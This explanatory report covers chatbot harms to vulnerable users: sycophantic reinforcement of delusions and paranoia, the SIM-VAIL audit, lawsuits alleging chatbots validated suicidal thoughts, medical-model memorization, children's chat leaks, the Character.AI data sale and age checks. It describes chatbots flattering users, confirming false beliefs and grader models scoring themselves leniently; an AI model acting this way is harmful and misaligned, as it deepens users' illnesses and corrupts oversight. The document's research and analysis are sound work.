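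Sycophancy can harm people who are not ill. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found sycophantic answers across the leading models. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else, but also made them trust and prefer the model more. Users are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by switching to a franker product.

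Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's agreement can start a feedback loop in users with mental illness. For example, a man in the early stages of psychosis might tell a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he came into the room. The chatbot replies that this must have hurt and that he is right to trust his instincts. He feels understood and mentions a van outside his house. The model predicts its next reply from the whole conversation, which now contains his suspicions and its own earlier agreement, so it is likely to agree again. Each reply also looks to him like confirmation from an informed outsider. The paper's title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

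A chatbot can also reinforce a healthy person's false beliefs, but several features of mental illness make such a conversation harder to leave. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Many people with psychiatric diagnoses are also isolated, so they have fewer friends or relatives to contradict the chatbot. Someone with severe social anxiety may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so get less practice with people who might. If the chatbot disagrees, the user can tell it to behave differently or start a new conversation.

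Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this idea in 300 simulated conversations about an upsetting event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with more or less paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten exchanges, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model adapts to paranoid text, but it shows very little about how a paranoid person would respond, because a model also played the user.

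The evidence from real patients is anecdotal. Two members of the team have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, and the paper cites press reports of delusions, violence and suicide. But the illness may itself lead someone who is becoming psychotic to start talking to a chatbot for hours. Dohnány and colleagues accept that cause and effect are hard to separate, that "many aspects" of their proposal are speculative, and that nobody knows how common such loops are. Three of them work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

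Their emphasis on emotional attachment may be partly wrong. In one study they cite, users' belief that a chatbot was intelligent predicted changes in their answers to general-knowledge questions better than their belief that it was conscious did. If this also applies to delusions, a cold and authoritative chatbot could be as dangerous as an affectionate one.

### SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations

The largest test of this idea is SIM-VAIL, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. An earlier version, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), sets out the method. The team created 30 user profiles by combining each of five kinds of vulnerability with each of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims included getting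 the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky plan or act as the user's only friend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbot models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

Other models then graded the chatbots' behavior from 1 to 10 on 13 scales relevant to mental health. Some covered obvious failures, such as encouraging self-harm. Others covered replies that would help many people but can harm those with certain conditions. Telling someone with OCD that their hands are clean is kind and may be true, but the relief is brief and teaches them to ask again, which maintains the illness. As with the diet advice for the girl with anorexia, checking the reply for false statements would not reveal the harm.

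Concerning behavior was most common with simulated psychosis and mania and least common with OCD. It tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with psychosis and mania, although in some conversations the chatbot began badly and then improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behavior and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the products people use now.

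In at least 518 of the 810 conversations, a chatbot wrote a message that scored 7 or higher for concerning behavior. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using the results to estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use. Unlike most people, the simulated users pushed toward a harmful aim in every conversation.

### What the doctors' ratings can answer

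The study originally involved no real people. Simulated users might write in ways that patients never would, and a model that grades other models might share their blind spots. The *Peer Review File* for the Nature Medicine article shows that one reviewer found the original conclusions unpersuasive for this reason. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors (24 in the UK and three in the US), who gave 491 ratings of single exchanges. The doctors did not know which model had written each reply or how the automatic grader had scored it.

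The doctors rated the realism of the simulated messages at 4.14 out of 5 on average. Their safety ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automatic grader's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would mean none. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed less, with a correlation of 0.41. The grader is therefore about as good as one doctor at ranking replies by safety, but doctors often disagree about which replies are unsafe. This is the clinical validation referred to in the title of the published article, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*.

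The ratings leave the main claim largely untested. Each doctor saw one message and one reply, so none assessed whether risk built up over a conversation. Only one psychiatrist, the study's lead author, checked whole conversations. The doctors did not have to be specialists. Of the 11 who named their field, nine were general doctors or family physicians, one was an anesthesiologist, and one listed "other". Above all, a doctor's opinion that a reply looks dangerous does not show that the reply would make a patient worse.

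Another reviewer pointed out that rising risk does not prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse regardless of what the user wrote. The researchers therefore went back to the first clearly concerning reply in each suitable conversation. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one made the chatbot's reply much less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a safer one lowered the score of its next reply by 0.68 points, and the difference was still 0.42 points four exchanges later.

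The first result is good evidence that the user influences the chatbot, which is half of the loop. The second suggests that one better reply helps, but by less than a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence for the other half, that the chatbot influences the user, is weaker. The simulated user had instructions to keep pursuing its aim, and it became only slightly less insistent after a safer reply. A frightened person might calm down much more, or might close the chat and look for a chatbot that agrees.

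A smaller problem with the automatic grading is that models can be lenient toward themselves. When the researchers asked four models to grade conversations that included their own, each model scored itself more leniently than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. None of the nine chatbots tested graded whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was rated safest, also scored the individual exchanges, including its own. It favored itself by only 0.21 points in the four-model test, so this leniency probably did not decide the result.

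A third reviewer comment concerned what counts as harm. Most friends and relatives would reassure someone with OCD, and therapists for psychosis deliberately validate a patient's feelings. The reviewer asked whether society expects chatbots to do better than untrained people. The researchers answered that it should, because companies design these systems and offer them to millions of people at any hour, and because many users regard them as authorities. They would treat encouragement of self-harm as a failure in any context, but judge reassurance by how often it recurs and what it supports. A good reply to the man who suspects his colleagues could acknowledge that he is frightened without agreeing that they are plotting.

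### Children's beliefs

Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety education group, published *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) in a series on *Artificial Intimacy*, a 2026 report on AI companions by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The article describes a child who sees a controversial claim on TikTok, hears friends discuss it and asks a chatbot whether it is true. Checking with another source is sensible, but the child cannot easily tell whether the chatbot is correcting the claim or adapting its answer to an opinion in the question.

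The article cites a Pew survey in which about one in five American teenagers got news from chatbots.

In 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and examined 1,800 replies. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk. With ten replies per conversation, the share of conversations containing a high-risk reply could be anywhere from one in thirty, if those replies were clustered together, to one in three, if they were spread out. Companion products did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The harmful replies mostly supported conspiracy theories and did not directly encourage violence, so a parent who checked a chat history for threats or slurs might miss them.

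These were controlled tests, and no children took part. Glickman and Sharot suggest that children may adopt a system's biases more readily than adults because their knowledge is more flexible, but they tested only adults. The article also cites two experiments with 14,779 British adults, which tested whether talking to an AI for about seven minutes could persuade people to take real political actions, such as signing petitions. It is reasonable to worry that children are at least as easy to influence. Researchers could test this by asking children about a harmless topic, such as whether an unfamiliar animal is dangerous, letting them talk to a chatbot that is wrong about it, asking again a week later, and then correcting the error.

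### Lawsuits over self-harm and delusions

Families have taken some of these questions to court. A complaint states what one side intends to prove, and a judge who lets it proceed usually assumes for the moment that its factual claims are true. Neither the complaint nor the judge's ruling establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an intense emotional and sexualized relationship and contributed to his suicide. In May 2025, the judge allowed most claims to go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, which ended the dispute without a ruling on what caused the boy's death.

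The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its court response, it claims that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around the chatbot's safety measures, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

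Both sides' descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still agree in other messages that nobody else understands the user. Such a conversation would look safe if judged by the number of warnings and uniformly dangerous if judged by a selection of the worst replies. A court would need to see the whole exchange and evidence about the boy's life outside it.

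Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who say ChatGPT fed delusions or caused other serious psychological harm. In December, the estate of an 83-year-old woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. These complaints describe something close to the loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, in which a chatbot repeatedly confirms a belief that people around the user would have questioned.

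Like the bromide poisoning, these cases can't show how often chatbots do harm, but the chat records could help researchers study long conversations with real users. SIM-VAIL stopped after ten exchanges with an invented user, while some of the people in these cases messaged a chatbot for months. With the families' consent, psychiatrists could compare those records with medical notes to check whether the false belief or the chatbot's agreement came first.

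## What can happen to the personal data of a child or a patient?

The chat records in these lawsuits exist because companies keep what their users type. If a 14-year-old girl tells a companion chatbot that she has anorexia, the company will almost certainly store the message and may train a model on it. An employee might read it, a stranger might find it on a badly protected server, and the company might sell it along with the rest of the business. A model might also reveal her illness to someone else, but so far the evidence for that comes mainly from experiments, while the best-documented incidents all involve stored messages.

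### Storage, staff review and training

Most chatbots run on company servers, so a child's message leaves her phone as soon as she sends it. The company saves the message so that she can return to the conversation later, and attaches other information to it. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS' PRIVATE CHATS* (2026), Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and each chat is tied to the user's profile, IP address (which identifies an internet connection) and potentially other location data. A child could therefore be easy to trace even if she never typed her surname.

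Deleting a chat doesn't always erase it. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

Employees and contractors read some conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software sends human reviewers conversations about plans to harm others, and that the reviewers may report serious threats to the police. With millions of conversations a day, the chance that someone reads a given message is small. It is probably higher for messages about self-harm or starvation, because companies design filters to find them. Age checks and parental alerts also require more data about young users.

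Whether a company trains on the message depends on the product and its settings. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University, examined the policies of six leading American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Users could often opt out, but a 14-year-old is unlikely to look for the setting. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it promised not to train its main models on conversations there, but it did not make the same promise for health questions in ordinary chats.

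Character.AI acknowledges that it trains on users' conversations and that this data may contain personal information, as Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The sources Jones cites include no court ruling on the allegation.

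### What counts as memorization

Training can make a passage so probable that a model reproduces it word for word, even though the model doesn't keep a searchable copy of its training text. Researchers call this *memorization*. It is more likely when a passage appears many times in the training text, so a girl who mentions her illness every night is at greater risk than one who mentions it once.

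The usual test gives a model the opening of a training document and lets it continue. Software then looks for long stretches that match the original, often at least 30 tokens in a row. A token is a word or part of a word, so 30 tokens are usually a little over 20 words.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, applied this test to several medical models. They also trained two models to diagnose diseases from 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. One of these was a version of Llama 3, a general model from Meta. Its memorization rate depended heavily on how much of the record it received:

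| Opening text supplied | Before training on the records | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The middle column shows that 7.24% of the original model's answers matched these records after a long opening, even though the model had not trained on them. Medical notes are repetitive, so a model can sometimes produce the next 30 tokens without having seen the patient's file.

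Across 10,000 answers, the trained model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The number of patients exposed may be smaller, because one answer can contain several identifiers and some names may belong to doctors, as in the paper's example. An attacker who could supply the opening of a record would also already have part of it.

Training on the records raised the share of test cases in which the model's first choice of diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. In the other model, memorization had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy peaked at the seventh, so stopping training early enough to avoid that increase would have meant lower accuracy.

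Some memorization is desirable. A parent who asks about a child's medicine wants the model to recall the exact dose. Li and colleagues read 800 long passages that another medical model had copied from its training text, and found that 118 contained useful drug information and 192 were the same website disclaimer, which is harmless but useless. A memorization rate that combines drug instructions, disclaimers and patients' histories is therefore a poor measure of privacy risk.

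### An appointment reminder as a key

An attacker who knows a patient may have much less information than the opening of their record contains. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what such an attacker could learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 American family practices, without removing names from the notes. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive entries in their history: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

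The researchers gave the model some facts about a patient and had it write a medical note. GPT-5 then checked whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. To separate memorization from guesswork, they compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched by age, sex and number of notes. For each diagnosis, each group had 100 patients with it and 100 without it.

The score in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the diagnosis above one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated it from the notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

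| What the attacker knows | Average score | Increase due to training on the patient's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, the name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location | 0.739 | 0.223 |

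The details in the last row are roughly those in an appointment reminder. A parent, partner or billing clerk could know all of them without seeing the medical record. With these details, the score reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The HIV score was about 0.5 for similar patients outside the training data, so almost all of the model's success came from training on the patient's notes.

When the model used these details and disclosed an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. That figure would be lower in ordinary use, because about half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.8% of the patients in the training data. If the model made mistakes at the same rates among all the patients in the training data, only about 80% of its disclosures would be right. An abusive partner might still act on such a disclosure, and about 20% of the patients identified would suffer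 from a false accusation.

The model also copied text. When it was given the reminder's details, 95.9% of its notes contained at least one matching stretch of 30 tokens, and these notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's earlier notes. Giving the model details of one visit could therefore bring up information from others.

However, much of the copied text revealed nothing. Doctors use standard phrases in their notes, such as a statement that the patient has no chest pain or shortness of breath. Ronaghi and colleagues classified 36% of the copied tokens as this kind of template. Across the whole training set, 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Passages this common don't identify anyone, but a detail such as when a girl stopped eating may identify her even without her name.

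Exact matching can also miss a disclosure. A note that a patient takes HIV drugs reveals the infection even if its wording differs from the original, so the researchers measured diagnoses separately from copied text.

Doctors often paste parts of an old note into a new one, which makes memorization worse because the model trains on the same private history repeatedly. Among the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing repeated passages before training would be an easy precaution.

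The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of leak can happen, but it doesn't show how often. The model had not had the second stage of training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That stage might suppress copied notes, or make the model more likely to answer a direct question about a patient. In Li and colleagues' tests, up to 87% of the passages copied by either a model or its further-trained version were copied by both, so developers shouldn't assume that later training removes private text. An attacker would also need access to the model, which a hospital can restrict much more easily than a company can restrict access to a public chatbot.

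### Guessing a diagnosis that nobody typed

A model can also reveal a condition by inferring it from other facts. A person who takes lithium, for example, probably has bipolar disorder. Ronaghi and colleagues removed such medicines from the facts they gave the model, because it could have inferred the diagnosis from them without having memorized anything about the patient.

Suppose the 14-year-old never mentions anorexia, but in one week asks about calories, cold hands and missed periods. Suppose also that 1% of girls her age have anorexia, and that 60% of girls with it and 2% of girls without it ask about all three in a week. Among 10,000 girls, 60 with anorexia and 198 without it would ask. Knowing her questions would therefore raise the company's estimate of the chance that she has anorexia from 1% to 60/258, or about 23%.

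This is enough for an advertiser to target her with diet products, but the guess would be wrong for more than three-quarters of the girls who asked. A company that stored the guess as fact would give many healthy girls a false psychiatric record.

Language models make it easy to guess personal details from what someone writes. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, in *Beyond Memorization* (2024), asked models to infer the location, income, sex and other characteristics of Reddit users from their real comments. The best model's first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. The study didn't cover diagnoses, and the comments were public, but private chats with a companion chatbot usually reveal far more about a person than a few comments do. Deleting a statement such as "I have anorexia" would therefore not remove everything that points to the condition.

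### Toys with open databases

In January 2026, security researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console of Bondu, which makes AI-enabled stuffed animals. The console held more than 50,000 chat logs. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, it also showed children's names, birth dates, family details and preferences. Bondu quickly closed the console and reported no evidence of misuse by anyone else. The OECD recorded the case in its AI incident monitor as *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

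A much larger case followed in October. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports, citing an investigation by The Verge, that a flaw let the researcher Sammy Azdoufal access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko robot. That is about 190 per robot. The flaw also left the robots open to remote takeover. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), a Greek report on the same case, adds that the exposed data included thousands of children's profiles.

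In both cases, researchers proved that strangers could access the data, but not that criminals had done so. A company's statement that it found no misuse is only as reliable as its records of who logged in. Neither leak depended on memorization, and a more accurate or less biased model would not have prevented either one. These were ordinary security failures, made worse because children tell a talking toy things they would never enter in a form.

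Users sometimes publish their own chats without realizing it. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches, some of them about mental health. The users had created links to share them and had ticked a box that let search engines find them. A teenager who only wanted to send a link to one friend could easily have misunderstood this option, which OpenAI has since removed.

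### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also pass on data when it goes bankrupt. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license substantially all of its assets, including its models and its users' conversations.

*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. Users had reason to think their chats were private. The company wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and when a user asked about privacy, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space". But the office called the policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some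 chat histories.

American bankruptcy law lets a court appoint an independent expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to advise on a sale of personal data. The Trustee's office asked for one, and Jones reports that it appointed Lucy Thomson on November 18. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, Nguyen (2026) credits the state's attorney general with securing this review.

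By then, Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder was formed one day before its selection, and that it offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some debts. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

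In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said included more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and in others the characters had drawn children into explicit sexual conversations. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

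After the auction on December 1, the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Under the terms, the buyer gets adults' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts and associated data of users under 18. The court has not yet approved the sale. Hearings are scheduled for December 7 and 8.

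Character.AI objects that it is not selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and needs the chat histories so that users can continue their conversations. That is fair, and many adults would be upset to lose their histories. But the announcement mentions only the buyer's commitment to high privacy standards, and no contractual limit on using or reselling the chats.

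The exclusion of minors has gaps too. If it relies on the age in a user's account, it will miss a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19. It may also miss someone who wrote about her eating disorder at 16 and has since turned 18. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of chats that people created as minors, whatever their age now.

The buyer also gets the models. Jones argues that deleting children's conversations doesn't prove that a model trained on them contains no trace of them, and the experiments on memorization support this. Deleting the conversations also leaves the company with the commercial value of that training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has sometimes required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy the data that its Kurbo program had collected from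 children under 13 and any models built with it. The attorneys general cited such cases, but the announced terms require nothing similar.

### A 14-year-old between two American laws

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) mainly covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data on their behalf. If the girl types her diagnosis into her clinic's own chatbot, HIPAA normally applies. If she types the same words into a companion app, it doesn't, even if the character calls itself a doctor. If an adult downloads lab results from a hospital and uploads them to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA doesn't cover that copy either.

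The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to get a parent's verified consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, such as a talking toy, and to others that know a particular user is under 13. It doesn't cover older children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) strengthened its COPPA rule in 2025. Companies now need separate consent to disclose a child's data to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service, which the FTC says include training AI. They also may not keep the data indefinitely.

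A 14-year-old who confides in a companion app therefore falls outside both laws. She still has some protection, because federal and state laws prohibit companies from deceiving consumers, and some states have their own rules on health data. The attorneys general relied largely on such laws in the Character.AI case. But a law against deception mainly holds a company to its promises, so it protects her less if the company promises little.

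The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whichever company holds it. It treats health data as especially sensitive, and a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, so it should apply to a diagnosis that a company infers from a child's questions. Children can consent to online services on their own only once they reach an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. People can also demand a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion.

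Personal data are difficult to delete from a trained model, because nobody can find the girl's sentence among billions of numbers and remove it. European regulators decide case by case whether a model still contains personal data, partly by asking how likely it is that someone could extract them. Jones notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, has named deleting the whole model as a possible remedy for unlawful training. That would be very expensive for the company, so the threat of deletion may do more good than actually deleting the model.

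### Ways to protect the data, and their costs

*De-identification* removes names, addresses and other identifying details from a record before anyone trains a model on it. One method under HIPAA requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates and small geographic areas. This makes the data less useful, since a model can't learn how fast a disease progresses if the dates are gone.

De-identification is also imperfect. Li and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, though 23 of these were only the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list. More worryingly, the same answers contained 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol abuse and unusual treatments, which the software was not designed to remove. Several such details together can identify a person in a small town. Ronaghi and colleagues add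 that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. Let D be a set of training data that includes the girl's chats, and D′ the same set without them. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

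Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, and for every person in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the girl's chats were in the training data. If we ignore δ, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise that estimate above 52.5% when ε = 0.1. When ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee, although real attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows.

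Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Developers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the adjustments made to the model during training. The noise makes the model less accurate, particularly about rare things. A disease shared by only three patients in the data looks much like a private detail about three people, so a procedure that hides the private detail tends to hide the disease too. The loss of accuracy would probably affect patients with rare diseases more than anyone else.

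A developer must also choose whether to protect each record separately or all of a person's records together. The patients in Ronaghi's experiment had an average of 14 notes each. For a patient with 14 notes, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note can weaken to as much as ε = 14, which is practically no guarantee. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from inferring anorexia from a girl's questions, because the model learns that pattern from many people. It doesn't protect the original chats on the company's server either.

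*Local processing* addresses that problem by running the model on the phone, toy or hospital computer, so messages don't have to reach the company. But a cheap toy can't run a leading model, and smaller models tend to make more mistakes. The company also can't see when its product gives dangerous advice. Anyone who picks up the device may be able to read the chats, which may be the greater danger for a teenager who is hiding an illness from her family.

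*Short retention* means deleting chats after a fixed period, such as 30 days. It is probably the most useful protection against the incidents that have happened so far, because a company can't leak or sell conversations it no longer has. It does little about memorization if the company has already trained a model on the chats. It can also harm users, since a health assistant that has lost the record of an allergy after a month may recommend the wrong medicine. A company could avoid this by keeping a short list of important facts that the user can see and correct, and deleting the conversations they came from.

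Deletion would also destroy evidence that courts and researchers need, such as the old chats in the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Giving users a copy before deletion would preserve some of that evidence, although a teenager who is hiding the conversations is unlikely to keep one.

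## Do the protections built for children work?

Most protections for children start only once the company knows or guesses that a user is a child. The 15-year-old with anorexia gave a false age when she signed up, so even a chatbot that is careful with teenagers may treat her as an adult. Tests suggest that filters against explicit content work fairly well, but that age checks and alerts to parents are much less reliable.

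### Guessing a user's age

The simplest age check is to ask for a birth date, but anyone can make one up, so ChatGPT also runs a program that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the program uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use the product and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of their conversations. If the program predicts that the user is a minor, the account moves into a restricted mode. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age.

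Age estimation can fail by treating a child as an adult or an adult as a child. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, measured both errors. Their system searches a conversation for clues such as a school timetable or a work shift. On 1,665 Chinese test dialogues, half of them with minors, the best version missed about 10% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults as minors. A version that was not given similar past cases and other background information missed 8% of the minors and wrongly flagged 14% of the adults.

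Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and the error rates stay the same:

| Version | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | 90 | 10 | 56 |
| Without background information | 92 | 8 | 127 |

The second version would protect two more minors and restrict 71 more adults. Even with the best version, 56 of the 146 people in the restricted mode, or 38%, would be adults, because the chatbot has many more adult users than minors. A company that worries most about missing children might accept restricting these adults. The adults would lose some content or have to show their face to another company's software, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who resent that.

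Zhang's dialogues were synthetic, and real ones may be harder to judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Fewer probably got the adult version, because some would have given their real age.

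Small children mostly talk to these systems instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to several models that process sound directly. Depending on the model and the type of recording, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers put the child over 13. Repeated attempts made a child more likely to pass at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in only 6.1% of its answers about one set of recordings with background noise, but over 27 tries per child, it judged 19 of the 28 children to be over 13 at least once. A product that lets users retry an age check would probably have a similar problem.

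A faulty software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, but the model still estimated an average age of 36.8 for children who were about seven and described their voices as mature and adult. Its output gave no sign of the fault. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-audio, refused every yes-or-no question about age. With this model, a product's error rate would have been 0% if it treated a refusal as "child" and 100% if it treated a refusal as "adult". These models are not the newest, and better ones may judge voices more accurately, but products using them would still need to deliver recordings intact and have a sensible rule for refusals.

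### Teen mode, parental controls and alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It adds instructions, filters and settings to the ordinary chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it reduces exposure to harmful content, steers pupils toward a tutoring mode when they try to take shortcuts on their homework, and reminds them to take breaks. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

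A parent can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. During Quiet Hours, which the parent sets, the teenager can't use ChatGPT. During Study Hours, new chats start in the tutoring mode. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't read the conversations, but may receive an alert about self-harm or disordered eating after trained reviewers judge the concern serious. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and includes no transcript. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent receives a notice if the teenager does.

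These protections work only if a parent knows about the account. Jiao and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of pupils aged 12 to 18 said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, while only 30% of parents knew about it.

### The October test

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the most detailed outside test of such a product. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

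Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused all explicitly romantic or sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or starvation. It declined to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, identified her fluttering heartbeat as dangerous and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother. This would be a far better answer for the girl with anorexia than standard diet advice, provided that ChatGPT put her in teen mode.

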